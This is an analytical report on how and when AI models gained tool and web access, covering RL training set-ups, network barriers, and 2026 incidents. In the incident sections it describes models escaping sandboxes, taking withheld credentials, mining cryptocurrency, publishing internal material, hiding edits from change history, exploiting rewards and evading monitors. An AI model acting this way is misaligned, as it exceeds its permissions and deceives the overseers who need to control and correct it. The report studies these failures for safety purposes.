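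The 381 days measure how far behind Anthropic was with a product. They span several models, most of which Anthropic had replaced by the time search arrived. For the question of quarantine, 24 days is the better figure, because it measures how long one set of weights was in public use without a search tool. Free users got search on 27 May, five days after Claude 4 came out, so many of them probably first used Claude's search and the new model at about the same time.

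The model was less cut off than even the 24-day figure suggests. On 22 October 2024, 149 days before the chatbot could search, Anthropic had let API customers give Claude 3.5 Sonnet control of a computer. If the computer had a browser and a network connection, the model could read live web pages and fill in forms. Anthropic advised customers to run it in a virtual machine with few privileges and to restrict which sites it could reach. This was a mild form of the containment that Babcock and colleagues had described, except that the customer had to set it up.

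API customers could give Claude tools even earlier. In May 2024, 87 days after the release of Claude 3, Anthropic made this feature generally available. Customers described their own tools to the model, Claude wrote a request to use one, and the customer's program carried out the request and returned the result. A programmer could therefore connect Claude 3 to a search engine without waiting for Anthropic to build anything.

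Of these routes, Anthropic opened search last, although a search tool gives a model much less reach than a mouse and keyboard do. That order would be strange if Anthropic had been keeping Claude offline as a precaution. More likely, it put its effort into what programmers wanted and came late to a feature that mattered mostly to chatbot users. The chief executive, Dario Amodei, had said in January 2025 that Anthropic was working on internet search but gave no date, according to BGR's *Claude 3.7 Sonnet AI now supports web search* (2025).

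### When tools at launch became normal

At OpenAI, the lag disappeared with GPT-4o and returned with o1-preview. GPT-4o, released in May 2024, could use the browsing and data analysis tools already built for GPT-4. Four months later, OpenAI released o1-preview, the first of its reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before they answer. It could not browse, run code or accept files. OpenAI added Python data analysis to its successor, o1, on 18 March 2025, more than six months after o1-preview came out. Although OpenAI had two years' experience with tools, it had released its most advanced model without them, and it presented this as a sign that the product was unfinished, not as a safety measure.

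The lag for search and code fell to zero with o3, released on 16 April 2025. OpenAI wrote that its reasoning models could now "agentically use and combine every tool within ChatGPT", and it had trained o3 to decide when to use them. In one sense the lag was negative, because OpenAI's deep research product, which browses the web for many minutes to write a report, had been running on a version of o3 since 2 February 2025, 73 days before customers could choose o3 itself. Microsoft's Bing had likewise run on GPT-4 before customers could choose that model, but with deep research OpenAI announced from the start which model it was using.

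Customers who built their own products on o3 had to wait for OpenAI's ready-made tools. The company added its code interpreter to the main API for such work on 20 May 2025, 34 days after o3's release. The delay meant extra programming for these customers but did not limit what o3 could access, because they could already supply their own tools.

Computer control came about a year after search and code. On 11 March 2025 OpenAI gave programmers a separate model for operating a computer. On 5 March 2026, 359 days later, it built the ability into GPT-5.4, one of its main models. GPT-5.5 had it from its first day in the API, 24 April 2026, along with web search and a hosted shell (a command line on a computer that OpenAI runs). A new kind of access thus tended to appear first in a special version and then in the general model, and later general models had it at launch.

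OpenAI also loosened the restriction that had looked most like isolation, the lack of an internet connection in its code interpreter. The first ChatGPT users received the offline version in 2023. On 10 February 2026, 1,055 days later, OpenAI added networking support to the containers in which its API runs a model's code.

Anthropic reached the same position with Claude 4, which had search, code execution and computer control available on its release day, 22 May 2025. According to Anthropic's *Release notes*, Claude Fable 5.2 (November 2026) also supports computer control.

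Google never had a public lag for web search, because Gemini 1.0 Pro arrived on 6 December 2023 inside Bard, a chatbot that could already use Google's search engine. A year later, the first public version of Gemini 2.0 Flash included code execution. Google was slower with computer control, which it first gave to selected testers and then, in October 2025, offered to programmers in a version of Gemini 2.5 Pro built for it.

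xAI had no lag for live data either. Its first model, Grok-1, used current posts from X, Musk's social network, when early users got access in November 2023. This is a narrower connection than a browser, since the model only reads. But anyone with an account on X could write text that the model might take in, which makes it a poor fit for any idea of isolation. Grok 4 had web search and a code interpreter from its release in July 2025. By March 2025, ETCentric's *Real-Time Web Access Informs Claude 3.7 Sonnet Responses* (2025) could list ChatGPT, Grok 3, Copilot, Perplexity and Gemini as services that already retrieved live web pages.

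Google owned a search engine and xAI had access to a social network, so each could connect a model to current information without asking another company. OpenAI relied on Microsoft's Bing at first, and Anthropic had no such partner. The order in which the four companies closed the gap fits their access to data better than their reputation for caution. The two are hard to separate with only four companies, though, because Anthropic was the last to offer search and also talks the most about safety.

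### Models with public weights

The developer of an open-weights model publishes the weights, and anyone may download and run them. The Chinese company DeepSeek published R1, a reasoning model, on 20 January 2025 under a licence that allows almost any use. From then on, DeepSeek no longer decided what the model could access. A user could write a short program that passed R1's output to a search engine or a command line and returned the result to R1, which is essentially what OpenAI and Anthropic do on their own servers.

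DeepSeek's own release dates are a poor guide to when R1 could first use tools. The company's chatbot could combine R1 with web search at launch, but its official API did not let R1 request tools in the standard format until an update on 28 May 2025, 128 days after launch. For anyone who downloaded the weights in January, the lag was however long the extra programming took.

R1 had practical limits. It has 671 billion parameters, so running it in full takes a server with many expensive processors, although companies that rent out such servers soon offered the model to people without one. It works only with text, so it could operate a browser through the text of a page but could not look at a screen. DeepSeek had trained it mainly on problems in mathematics, programming and logic, not on long tasks with tools, so an early user who connected it to a computer got a rather unreliable agent.

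That last limit soon disappeared. On 11 July 2025 another Chinese company, Moonshot AI, published the weights of Kimi K2, which it had trained specifically to use tools over many steps, so the public received that ability on the same day as the weights.

A developer can isolate an open model for as long as it likes before publishing it, but cannot cut off the model's access to tools afterwards. OpenAI switched off ChatGPT's browser for about three months in 2023, but neither DeepSeek nor Moonshot AI could do this to a copy on somebody else's server. Training also has no definite end, because users can go on changing the weights. They can train the model to use new tools, or train away its refusals, and no outside tester will have examined the result. Although open models had the shortest interval between the end of training and tool access, anyone who thinks a quarantine should depend on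 what a model can do has a stronger case for applying it to them, because the decision to connect them cannot be reversed.

### The reasons the companies gave

When companies explained why they added tools, they wrote about usefulness. Anthropic gave accuracy as its reason for adding web search, since a model that can look things up does better on questions about recent events. Engadget's *Anthropic's Claude chatbot can now search the web too* noted that Claude's knowledge had until then stopped in October 2024, and described Anthropic as "playing catchup" with OpenAI. Willison called the feature "sorely needed" and wrote that its absence had been one of the main reasons to keep using other companies' models. As a customer, he was describing more or less the commercial pressure that Gwern had predicted.

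Test scores were a second reason. In April 2025 OpenAI published BrowseComp, a set of questions whose answers are short and easy to check but very hard to find on the web. GPT-4o answered 0.6% of them without browsing and 1.9% with it. The deep research system, which OpenAI had trained to browse persistently, answered 51.5%. Web access alone therefore added very little, and nearly all the gain came from training the model to use it. By September 2026 OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reported 91.5% on the same test. A company that wants such scores has to train its model with tools, and selling the model without them would then waste much of that work.

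The companies also wanted to sell agents. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, told reporters that progress had been held up because people had to write connectors, the programs that link a model to each separate application. He said an agent could fill out forms and move across web pages by itself if it could control a computer well enough, according to TechRepublic's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6 Astra as Brockman Says the ‘AGI Era’ Has Arrived*. A connector also has a safety function, because it limits the model to the actions its developer provided, much as WebGPT's short list of commands did. A model that operates the screen can do whatever the logged-in user can do, unless something else prevents it.

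Neither Anthropic's announcement of web search nor OpenAI's notes on o1 and o3 mention holding back search or code execution until a model passed a safety test. A company that had done this would probably have said so when the tool arrived, because it could take credit for being careful. Launch announcements are advertisements, however, so the omission doesn't show that nobody inside the companies worried about risk. OpenAI listed the dangers of plugins at some length in 2023, and later system cards discuss the risks of computer control in detail.

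### GPT-6 Astra on its first day

OpenAI introduced GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026. OpenAI's model page *GPT-6 Astra* lists web search, a code interpreter, a hosted shell and computer control as tools the model can use in the API. The company's browser could not submit a form in 2023, but filling out online forms is now the first example OpenAI gives of Astra's computer skills, followed by updating customer records and organising a calendar. OpenAI also wrote that Astra can install and test software. On a test of long computer tasks, Astra scored 72.6% and took about 40 minutes per task. The previous flagship, GPT-5.6 Sol, scored 65.7% and took about 75 minutes.

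Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026) reported that the model went first to a limited set of organisations. OpenAI promised all paying users access "over the coming days". A day later, the head of Codex, OpenAI's programming agent, wrote that the rollout had reached Plus, the ordinary paid plan, according to Notebookcheck. The date of API access is uncertain, because the changelog lists it on 3 September, while the launch post from the same day puts it a few days later. OpenAI gave paying users an extra usage reset for each day they had to wait.

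Plus subscribers could use Astra only in Codex and in Work, ChatGPT's agent for longer jobs. In the ordinary chat window they still had GPT-5.6 Sol. On 7 October, 34 days after Astra's debut, OpenAI brought a different GPT-6 model to the chat window for these users. Most subscribers could therefore give Astra computer tasks in September 2026 but could not chat with it, the reverse of March 2023, when subscribers could chat with GPT-4 but had to wait for its tools.

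On 29 September, 26 days after launching Astra, OpenAI introduced "dots", agents that run on Astra continuously, including between conversations. Each has its own permanent online computer in the cloud. OpenAI first offered them to subscribers of its more expensive plans.

OpenAI also rolled Astra out internally "weeks before launch", according to *GPT‑6 Astra*, its later post for businesses. Engineers used the model to track down a memory problem that was slowing Codex, and marketing staff used it to edit video. OpenAI did not say when the internal rollout began, so the interval between the end of training and staff use is unknown.

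### Models that went to selected partners first

The lags in the table are measured from general release, so they leave out any time when a finished model existed but was not available to the public. That time grew in 2026 for some of the most capable models. In April, Anthropic gave Claude Mythos Preview only to selected organisations because of its skill at finding and exploiting software flaws. Claude Fable 5 became the first model of that class to reach the public about two months later, on 9 June. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic releases its first Mythos-class model to the public*, noted that Anthropic had initially considered the model too dangerous to release.

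The public also received a restricted form of the model. Anthropic explained at the launch that Fable 5 passes queries on some sensitive topics to a less capable model, Claude Opus 4.8. *Behold Mythos!* reports that the version with fewer restrictions, Claude Mythos 5, went to partners in Project Glasswing, Anthropic's programme for finding and repairing flaws in important software. Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) reported that Anthropic planned to admit more vetted users but had no clear timeline. The same article reported that Mythos had needed 31 minutes in a recent test to write a working attack on a known flaw in the core of Windows.

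On 12 June, three days after the launch, the United States issued an export-control directive that led to the suspension of both models. By then, customers already had a model with full access to tools. The United States lifted the directive on 30 June, and Fable 5 was available worldwide again on 1 July, according to Claude Marketplaces.

OpenAI and Google also restrict access to some versions. OpenAI released GPT-5.6 Cyber, a model trained for security work, to separately approved users on 7 August 2026, 29 days after the general GPT-5.6 models. GPT-6 Cyber followed on 5 November, 63 days after GPT-6 Astra. Google offers a version of Gemini 3.8 Flash with looser limits on security work only to vetted defenders. Patience (2026), in *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra*, concluded that the laboratories deliberately make their off-the-shelf business products somewhat less capable than they know their models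 can be.

This is the best evidence that a closed interval has returned. In one respect it is stronger than anything from 2023, because Anthropic and OpenAI named a specific danger and withheld the ability that posed it. There is no announced date for ordinary users to get an unrestricted Mythos 5.

But these restrictions limit who can use the model and do not isolate it. A partner in Project Glasswing uses Mythos on real software, and OpenAI's approved security testers may run its models against real systems whose owners have agreed. The model is therefore used on outside systems early, by people who can do more with it than most. There is a good case for this, since defenders get time to repair flaws before attackers have the same help. Restricting access protects against misuse by the public, but it offers much less protection against what the model itself might do, because the selected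 users receive the most capable version with the fewest limits.

The public's wait for new models also varied too much in 2026 to count as a general return to caution. It was about two months for a Mythos-class model and one day for Astra in ChatGPT's agent products, although OpenAI rated Astra's security skills at the highest level of its risk scale. Not every delay is about safety. In early September Google still had not released the large Gemini Pro model that its chief executive had led people to expect by mid-year, as Patience observed, though it had released four smaller Flash models since May. An outsider cannot tell whether such a model is still being examined, held up by a shortage of computing power or not good enough yet.

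## Tool use during training

A model that can search the web at release has usually learned to do so during RL, before the last change to its weights, so the interval between the end of training and tool access is negative. Tool access could come even earlier. *RL Excursions During Pre-Training* (2026) examined how early in pretraining RL can begin, and if a developer started RL with tools at that point, the model would be operating software while still learning to predict text.

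### The training loop

*Let It Flow* (2025), the report on Alibaba's agent model ROME, divides RL with tools into three stages. In the rollout, the model works on a task, such as finding the city where the director of the 1927 film *Metropolis* was born (Vienna). In the reward stage, a program scores the attempt, and in the training stage, an algorithm adjusts the weights.

1. The training software gives the model the question and a description of its tools, here a search engine and a page reader.
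2. The model writes out some reasoning and then a tool call, a short text in a fixed format that names the tool and the search terms.
3. A separate program recognises the call, runs the search and returns a list of titles, addresses and excerpts.
4. The model finds in the results that Fritz Lang directed the film. It makes a second call to open a page about Lang, and the program returns the text.
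5. The model gives its final answer, and a scoring program compares it with the stored one.
6. The algorithm adjusts the weights so that the choices made in high-scoring attempts become more likely and those in low-scoring attempts less likely. The adjusted model then starts on the next tasks.

The model makes several attempts at each question, and the scoring determines what it learns from them. *DeepResearcher* (Zheng, Fu and colleagues, 2025) scores an answer in the wrong format −1. Any other answer receives its F1 score, 2PR/(P + R), where P is the share of its words that appear in the correct answer and R is the share of the correct answer's words that appear in the model's answer. The algorithm then compares each attempt with the others at the same question. The table shows a simplified version of this comparison, which subtracts the group's average score of 0.17 from the score of each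 of four invented attempts.

| Final answer | Score | Score minus average |
|---|---|---|
| Vienna | 1 | +0.83 |
| Vienna, Austria | 0.67 | +0.50 |
| Berlin | 0 | −0.17 |
| Vienna, in the wrong format | −1 | −1.17 |

The second attempt loses a third of a point for adding the correct country. The last one found the right city but scores lower than the one that answered Berlin. More importantly for safety, the program checks only the final answer. If an attempt reached "Vienna" over a connection the model was not supposed to have, it would also score 1, and the algorithm would reinforce it. The WebGPT paper raised a similar concern about a model faking a Wikipedia reference.

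### Three degrees of connection

In step 3, the program can get its results from a stored or simulated web, from the outside world through a filter, or from the live web.

| Set-up | Realism | Money | Risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stored or simulated web | Lowest: pages do not change, and some information is missing | Expensive to build, cheap per request | Lowest, as long as the barrier around it holds |
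| Filtered connection | Depends on what the filter lets through | Staff must maintain the filter | A permitted route may lead further than intended |
| Live web | Highest | Fees and servers for every search and page | The model can affect real sites, copy answers and take in hostile text |

A model can act on a simulated site without the risks of acting on the real one. The ROME team used real product catalogues to build a web shop where the model could compare products and place orders without buying anything. *An FAQ on Reinforcement Learning Environments* lists clones of Airbnb and Excel as further examples. On the live web, a developer would have to forbid most such actions or have a person approve each one.

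Stored pages also make training more stable. *LiteResearcher* (2026) identifies the real web's noise and instability as the main bottleneck in training research agents, and describes a virtual copy with its own search and browsing tools. OpenAI had a similar problem with SWE-Lancer, a test made up of programming jobs. In July 2025 it removed the test's need for an internet connection, which it called "a primary source of variability" in an update to the o3 launch post (OpenAI, 2025).

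*Arctic-SWE* (2026), a paper on training programming agents, describes a network that blocks direct traffic to the outside and leaves open only a link to the training system and a source of software packages. The block has to be in the network itself, because a model can change settings inside its own sandbox.

The filter is meant to prevent cheating. Many programming tasks come from public projects, and the finished repair is often online. *Arctic-SWE* cites an audit of 731 attempts in which 57% of the cheating consisted of copying a published repair from the web. On SWE-bench Pro, a test of repairs to real software, one frontier model had retrieved the repair in 63% of its successes. When the auditors blocked access to both the web and the project's stored history, that model's score fell from 87.1% to 73.0%, and their own model's score fell from 74.7% to 54.0%.

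If a model copies answers during an evaluation, the developer can close the connection and correct the score. In training, the algorithm rewards copying, so the model does it more often, and *Arctic-SWE* concludes that a model that has learned to retrieve answers has to be retrained. Developers therefore have a commercial reason to keep models offline during this kind of training, even though the pressure Gwern described pushes them to connect the finished product.

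### DeepResearcher on real websites

Zheng and colleagues took the opposite view and trained on the live web. They started from Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a fairly small open model, and gave it a search tool and a tool for reading pages. To make sure the questions required these tools, they asked the model each one ten times without them and discarded the question if any response contained the answer. This check would probably have removed the *Metropolis* question. The final set had 80,000 questions, three quarters of which required facts from more than one source.

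In each training step, the model made 4,096 attempts (16 at each of 256 questions) with up to ten tool calls per attempt, so it could make up to 40,960 calls before the algorithm updated the weights. The researchers spread the work over 50 servers, but outside companies also limited the rate of requests. They mention limits of around 200 requests per second. At that rate, 40,960 calls to one provider would take almost three and a half minutes.

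Some websites detected the crawler and returned irrelevant content or nothing, so the software tried again. This passed some of the cost of training to the owners of those sites, who had not agreed to take part. The team also saved search results and reused them when the model repeated a query within a set period, such as seven days, partly because Google searches were expensive. The model therefore trained partly on stored results, even though the system had access to live search.

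During training, the model's average F1 score rose from 0.375 to about 0.55, and its number of tool calls increased. On one set of multi-step questions, it answered 66.6% correctly, compared with 37.7% for a system that searched the web by following a workflow written by people.

Zheng and colleagues concluded that training on the real web is "a fundamental requirement" for robust research abilities, but their evidence is weaker than that. Their agent, DeepResearcher, led the best agent trained by another method by at most 7.2 percentage points, or nine questions on a set of 125. An agent trained on a stored copy of Wikipedia did better than DeepResearcher on two of the seven sets by F1, the measure DeepResearcher had trained on. The rival agents also chose and read pages differently. Settling the matter would require training the same model by the same method on a stored copy of the web,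 a test that Zheng and colleagues do not report.

Other groups soon trained similar agents. *SFR-DeepResearch* (2025) describes agents with a search tool, a crawling tool and a Python interpreter. The *Step-DeepResearch Technical Report* (2025) describes training a model in a "real-world environment" where a judge scored whole research reports against a list of criteria.

### What the large developers disclose

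OpenAI's *Deep Research System Card* (2025) describes how the company trained its research agent with RL on browsing tasks. The model learned to search, click, scroll, interpret files and use Python in a sandbox. Some tasks had a definite answer and others came with grading criteria, and a reasoning model graded the attempts. IT Brief Australia quotes an OpenAI researcher's example in which the model analyzed medals at the Tokyo Olympics, alternating between reasoning, searching and processing the data with code.

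According to the system card, the finished product's Python tool was still offline, and the model could not compose web addresses freely, because an attacker might trick it into putting a user's secrets in one. The section on training does not specify whether the web pages used in training were live or stored.

OpenAI's launch post for o3 also leaves unclear what the model's tools were connected to during RL, though it states that the computing power for training increased by a factor of ten. OpenAI did report that when it tested the model with browsing switched on, the model sometimes found the exact answers to test questions online. OpenAI therefore blocked certain sites and had another model check each attempt for copying.

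Other companies have been no clearer. Microsoft AI (2026) wrote that RL taught its MAI-Thinking-1 model to "use external tools to interact with environments", which could describe any of the three set-ups. Zheng and colleagues (2025) listed the research agents of Google, OpenAI and xAI, and called the technical details of such commercial systems completely opaque.

In the online discussion *Is Mythos good at cyber because it kept hacking Anthropic*, a participant who seemed to write for Anthropic said that Claude Mythos Preview had sometimes reached the internet from sandboxes meant to restrict it, and had also gained more permissions than intended inside an RL environment without leaving the sandbox. At least some of Anthropic's training environments were therefore supposed to be closed. Nolan (2026) reported in *Anthropic follows OpenAI in pausing some AI training following rogue agent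 hacks* that Anthropic paused some of its RL in September 2026.

OpenAI became more specific in August 2026, after incidents of its own. *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) disclosed that the company had stopped work in its research clusters that could run code or "use tools that could access the internet". So until that summer, some of OpenAI's most advanced models had such tools in a research setting. This makes it more plausible that deep research or o3 trained on the live web in 2025, but does not prove it.

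On 23 October 2026, OpenAI announced a general rule in *Securing our frontier model training environment*. Campbell (2026), in *OpenAI says it's cutting off internet access for frontier model training*, described the rule as a response to a series of incidents. According to 林 (2026), in *OpenAI以離線網頁訓練前沿模型，限制代理連外*, all RL on OpenAI's frontier models now takes place in an "offline world" of indexed and stored pages. The models also can't access the live web in most evaluations.

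In one of the incidents, on 20 September, a research agent tasked with finding information about people got past the network filter and asked an outside chatbot a question. The monitoring system raised an alert and staff began to investigate, but the job ran for about two and a half more hours. Under the rules OpenAI published in August, staff had 30 minutes after the most serious alerts to rule out a false alarm, and were expected to pause the activity if they could not. OpenAI added further blocks and detection, and improved its system for stopping jobs, before frontier training resumed on 1 October.

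The offline world is not completely sealed either. 林 explains that OpenAI needs outside connections to run and monitor its experiments and cannot yet physically disconnect the whole infrastructure. OpenAI tested the barriers by letting GPT-6 Astra Cyber and an internal model attack an isolated copy of the research facility, with access to its source code and settings. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI cuts live internet from all frontier model training*, reported that the agents found holes caused by software flaws and configuration errors. OpenAI's staff confirmed the repairs.

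This test is demanding because an agent in training would normally know less about its surroundings. However, OpenAI designed the test and reported the results itself. METR examined OpenAI's internal monitoring as it stood on 21 July and did not assess later improvements.

### Unauthorised traffic from ROME

Early one morning, while the ROME team was training its model, Alibaba Cloud's firewall flagged a burst of security violations from the training servers. They included attempts to reach the internal network and traffic that looked like cryptocurrency mining. The team at first suspected an ordinary cause, such as a badly configured filter or an outside intruder, but the violations recurred over several runs, with no clear pattern in their timing.

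The team then compared the times of the alerts with its training records and found that the suspicious traffic consistently coincided with episodes in which the model was using tools and running code. The logs showed that the model itself had started the actions. In one case, it had opened an unauthorised connection to a computer outside Alibaba, a type of connection that can weaken the operator's control. It had also diverted processors from training to mine cryptocurrency. Neither action was requested in the tasks or needed to complete them.

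The sandbox failed to stop the problem. *Let It Flow* describes a system that restricts each sandbox's network access, but does not say whether these restrictions were in force at the time. A standard cloud firewall, which had not been built to watch AI models, caught the problem. The training curves, the graphs researchers use to follow a model's progress, had shown no sign of it.

The team responded by changing the training data. It sorted the problems into three categories: safety and security, controllability, and trustworthiness. It then built a system that plants hazards in ordinary tasks. In a code-editing task, for example, changing protected system files might look like a convenient shortcut. The team then produced examples of safe solutions for further training. In its account of the incident, the team describes no change to the network barrier and gives no figures for how often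 the behaviour occurred before or after the new training, so it is uncertain whether the training fixed the problem.

The cause of the behaviour is also uncertain. The team called the actions "instrumental side effects" of using tools under RL, meaning roughly that they were by-products of the model's pursuit of a high score. This is conceivable for the outside connection, since wider access might help with some tasks, but harder to believe of the mining, which used computing power and earned no reward.

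ROME may have picked up the behaviour before RL began. It had already trained on about 300 billion tokens (fragments of text) of synthetic records of stronger models working in simulated environments, and its base model's training data presumably included a good deal about mining. The account of the incident does not compare the model with its pre-RL version, which would help to show whether RL created the behaviour or only gave the model a chance to act on an existing tendency. If the tendency was already there, a test before the model received any tools might have found it.

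### What a later quarantine could still do

A quarantine after training might have revealed ROME's behavior, but too late to prevent the outside connection or the mining. ROME was not a frontier model, so the case suggests that less capable systems also need monitoring during training. The known damage was small, consisting of wasted computing power and some legal and reputational risk.

A developer who finds bad behavior in a model during a quarantine has to train the model again, which costs money and restarts the quarantine. A company under pressure to release might instead add a filter to the product and hope it blocks the behavior.

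Quarantining a model during training is difficult because RL produces a new version at every step. In DeepResearcher, each version used the tools in up to 4,096 attempts before the weights changed again. Nobody could examine every version before connecting it. A developer can instead test the model once before RL, build a barrier that holds for all the versions and monitor what they do behind it. OpenAI now requires monitoring for all RL with tools on models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol. It estimates that this monitoring uses about 20% as much computing power as running the monitored models.

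Training with tools also helps with safety, because it provides far more evidence about a model's behaviour than a few weeks of testing would. The developer has records of a very large number of attempts by a model being trained to score well. If the barrier holds and someone reads the records, training can serve part of the purpose that theorists intended for a quarantine. Alibaba's servers had recorded what ROME was doing, but the team only looked for the cause after the firewall triggered an alert.

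With OpenAI's stored web, a model still starts using tools before training ends, because it practises with a browser throughout RL, but its first contact with the live web can again come after training, since RL no longer provides that contact. This is the closest a large developer has come to the airgapped development that Altman suggested in 2015, although the infrastructure keeps some outside connections and the rule covers only training and most evaluations.

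A model trained this way has never dealt with a website that changes while it is reading, or with a stranger who replies. Its behaviour on the live web is therefore less certain when training ends, which makes an examination at that point more useful. Without one, the developer's staff may be the first people to see how the model behaves with a live connection.

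## Claude Mythos Preview: a 24-hour check before staff could use it as an agent

Until early 2026, Anthropic's employees could use a new Claude model as an agent while it was still in training, as soon as routine tests suggested that it was ready. In February 2026, the company made them wait another 24 hours for an early version of Claude Mythos Preview while it examined the model. Anthropic described this check in the system card it published on 7 April, when it released the model to selected organisations, and admitted that the check had missed the model's most worrying behaviour.

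### Staff access to earlier models

Anthropic's employees could use a snapshot of an earlier model once the company judged it ready based on tests during training. They could run it in Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, which edits files and runs commands. In Claude Code's auto mode, automated classifiers decide which actions to block, and the user doesn't approve each step. An unfinished model could therefore start changing the company's own code as soon as it had passed its tests.

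That practice was easier to defend when models needed constant supervision. Anthropic's staff found Mythos Preview so reliable that they often gave it more access than they had given earlier models and stepped in less, which increased the risk from its rare failures.

Results during training had suggested that Claude Mythos Preview would be very capable. Anthropic worried that the model might damage internal infrastructure. The company also wanted to reduce the risk that a misaligned model, one whose aims conflict with its developer's, would act against the company from inside the company's systems. For the first time, Anthropic arranged a review of a model's alignment before wide internal use.

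### A day of tests

For 24 hours, Anthropic kept the first deployable version out of Claude Code and its other agentic tools, and only a small testing group could use it. Staff from alignment, security and interpretability (the study of what happens inside a neural network) ran about a dozen short assessments in parallel. The table lists those Anthropic named.

| Assessment | What it could reveal |
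|---|---|
| A larger version of the usual automated audit | How the model behaves in many invented scenarios, with another AI model playing the user |
| The same audit with awareness of testing suppressed | Whether the model behaves worse when researchers dampen its internal signs of recognising a test |
| Tests of evading safeguards | Whether the model can do a hidden side task without a monitor noticing |
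| Checks for sandbagging | Whether the model deliberately does badly on tests of dangerous abilities |
| Reasoning in a single pass through the network | How much the model can work out without writing down its reasoning |
| Replay of a week of real internal coding prompts | What the model would do with work that staff had actually given to agents |
| Review of recent behaviour in RL | Which bad habits the model had already shown in training |
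| Attacks by security specialists | Whether the model would copy its weights out of the company or take its root cryptographic keys |

The replay was probably the closest to ordinary use, because employees had written the prompts for their own work. The team gave the prompts to the new model and used Anthropic's offline monitoring, an automated review of records afterward, to look for problems. But in a long session, the model's next action depends on what its earlier actions changed, and a replay can reproduce this only if the team also rebuilds the original environment.

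The team combined the findings into one recommendation, which research leaders reviewed before they lifted the block. These leaders also stood to benefit from the model's use, and Anthropic does not mention an outside reviewer in its account of the decision.

The 24-hour check partly met the standard for a quarantine, which requires a real separation and an examination that could keep the model isolated. A bad enough result could have kept the block in place, although Anthropic did not publish what would have counted as one. The separation was weaker. The block covered agentic tools inside the company, but the model also used tools in training, where it sometimes got past network restrictions. It reached the internet in about 0.01% of training episodes, to download data that gave it a shortcut, and tried to reach it in about 0.05%.

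### The 42 days before limited release

Anthropic made the model available to staff on 24 February 2026 and began the limited release 42 days later, on 7 April. Training continued between those dates. Anthropic called the February model the "first early version" and wrote that it adjusted the training at several points in response to the model's behavior in use.

The last change to the weights therefore came between 24 February, when staff began agentic use, and the limited release on 7 April. The interval from first agentic use to the end of training and the interval from then to the release add up to 42 days. Some pilot users outside the company received earlier versions before 7 April.

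Anthropic also rolled back three days of RL in February, according to its *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026). The model had started to write notes to "the reviewer" in its code and replies, even in tasks that mentioned no reviewer. It had also learned to exploit a reward for honesty by adding more and more disclaimers. Anthropic returned to a snapshot from before these habits and changed the training tasks to keep the model from learning them again. It did not say whether the rollback came before or after staff got access on 24 February.

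Rolling a model back to an older snapshot can remove a bad habit it has learned since, and losing three days of training to do so is a minor setback. But a rollback can't undo the model's actions, such as publishing a secret or deleting someone's work. This is the best argument for examining a model before employees connect it to their systems.

Anthropic described a 24-hour hold only for the first deployable version. But staff later worked with other snapshots, and the outside partners received a model that had been through several more rounds of changes.

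Under the limited release, partners could use the model only for defensive security work. Anthropic monitored them for misuse but did not block their requests, so that partners could study attacks. It urged them not to deploy the model where a reckless action could cause hard-to-reverse harm. Anthropic wrote that its Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP), a voluntary framework for managing catastrophic risks, had not required it to withhold the model from the public.

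### What the check found

The team found no evidence of coherent misaligned goals (roughly, consistent aims of the model's own that Anthropic would not want) and recommended going ahead. The snapshot refused to steal weights or root keys even when testers pressured it. In one test with malicious standing instructions, it told the user about them instead of carrying them out.

Other results were less reassuring. The snapshot was clearly better than its predecessor at completing hidden side tasks without a monitor flagging them. It could also reason more without writing anything down, which makes it more plausible that a bad plan would not appear in the text monitors read. It sometimes made up steps or inputs, and on difficult mathematics it submitted proofs that it knew were wrong. Anthropic judged that the model's skill made such behavior harder, but not impossible, to detect.

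Research leaders approved the model, although it was better at hiding things, because it did not seem inclined to use this ability against the company. The later incidents don't contradict that judgement, since Anthropic remained fairly confident that the model had no hidden goal and had been trying to finish users' tasks, though by means the users did not want. Much of the trouble came from this overeagerness, whereas the check had mostly tested for disloyalty.

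### What happened in internal use

Anthropic reported a few dozen significant incidents from internal deployment. Nearly all of them, including the most severe, involved earlier versions of the model.

In several cases, an early version obtained credentials that staff had deliberately withheld, including ones for messaging services and for Anthropic's source code and API. The limits on what the model could read had failed. In other cases, the model already had all the access it needed, and the only safeguard was an instruction. When a researcher asked it to stop one evaluation, it also stopped all other users' similar evaluations, despite specific warnings to be careful. Another time, it published internal technical material on a public site, which the user had not wanted.

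The best-known incident took place during a behavioural test. The model had a sandboxed computer that was supposed to reach only a few chosen services, and a simulated user told it to escape and send the researcher a message. It gained broad internet access and emailed the researcher, who was eating a sandwich in a park and did not expect the message. Without being asked, the model then posted details of its success on several hard-to-find public websites. Anthropic said that this computer was separate from the system that held the model's weights, and that the model had not shown that it could reach the weights or other internal systems.

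Some early versions also tried to hide what they had done. One obtained the exact answer to a question by a forbidden method, then reasoned that its submission should not look too accurate. Another made edits without permission and took steps to keep them out of the change history. Anthropic's researchers examined the network's internal activity during such episodes and found patterns associated with concealment and avoiding suspicion. They concluded that these versions were aware that the actions were deceptive, even where the written reasoning left that awareness unclear.

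Anthropic reported such attempts at concealment in fewer than 0.001% of interactions, and attempts to get around restrictions in less than 0.01% of completions (individual model outputs). These rates are low, but an AI company's staff can generate a great many completions, and Anthropic did not publish the number. At a hypothetical one million completions a day, a rate just under 0.01% would mean almost 100 attempts a day.

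Anthropic responded mainly by changing the training. It added filters after both the earlier versions and the final one had occasionally put confidential information on web pages that outsiders could open. It found no clear cases of a cover-up by the final version, but that version still took reckless shortcuts when the stakes were lower. Staff most often complained that the model kept trying when it should have waited for a person.

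The company also looked for causes in its training tasks. In April it stopped all changes to them for about a month and flagged more than 10% of those in use for faults, ranging from rewards the model could cheat to tasks that did not work. It returned the flagged tasks to use only after repairing them. Anthropic suspects that such faults contribute substantially to misaligned behaviour. In a later experiment, it deliberately trained a model on 80 faulty tasks, and in simulations that model broke out of its sandbox and attacked other systems. Anthropic's public models did not behave as badly in the same simulations.

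### Why a day was not enough

Anthropic gave three reasons why the check had missed the worst behaviour.

- The automated audit could not convincingly imitate very long sessions, and many of the worst actions were so rare that they would show up only in a large number of transcripts.
- A small testing group kept the model contained but could not try it in as many settings as the whole staff later did.
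- With only 24 hours, the testers concentrated on the most blatant failures.

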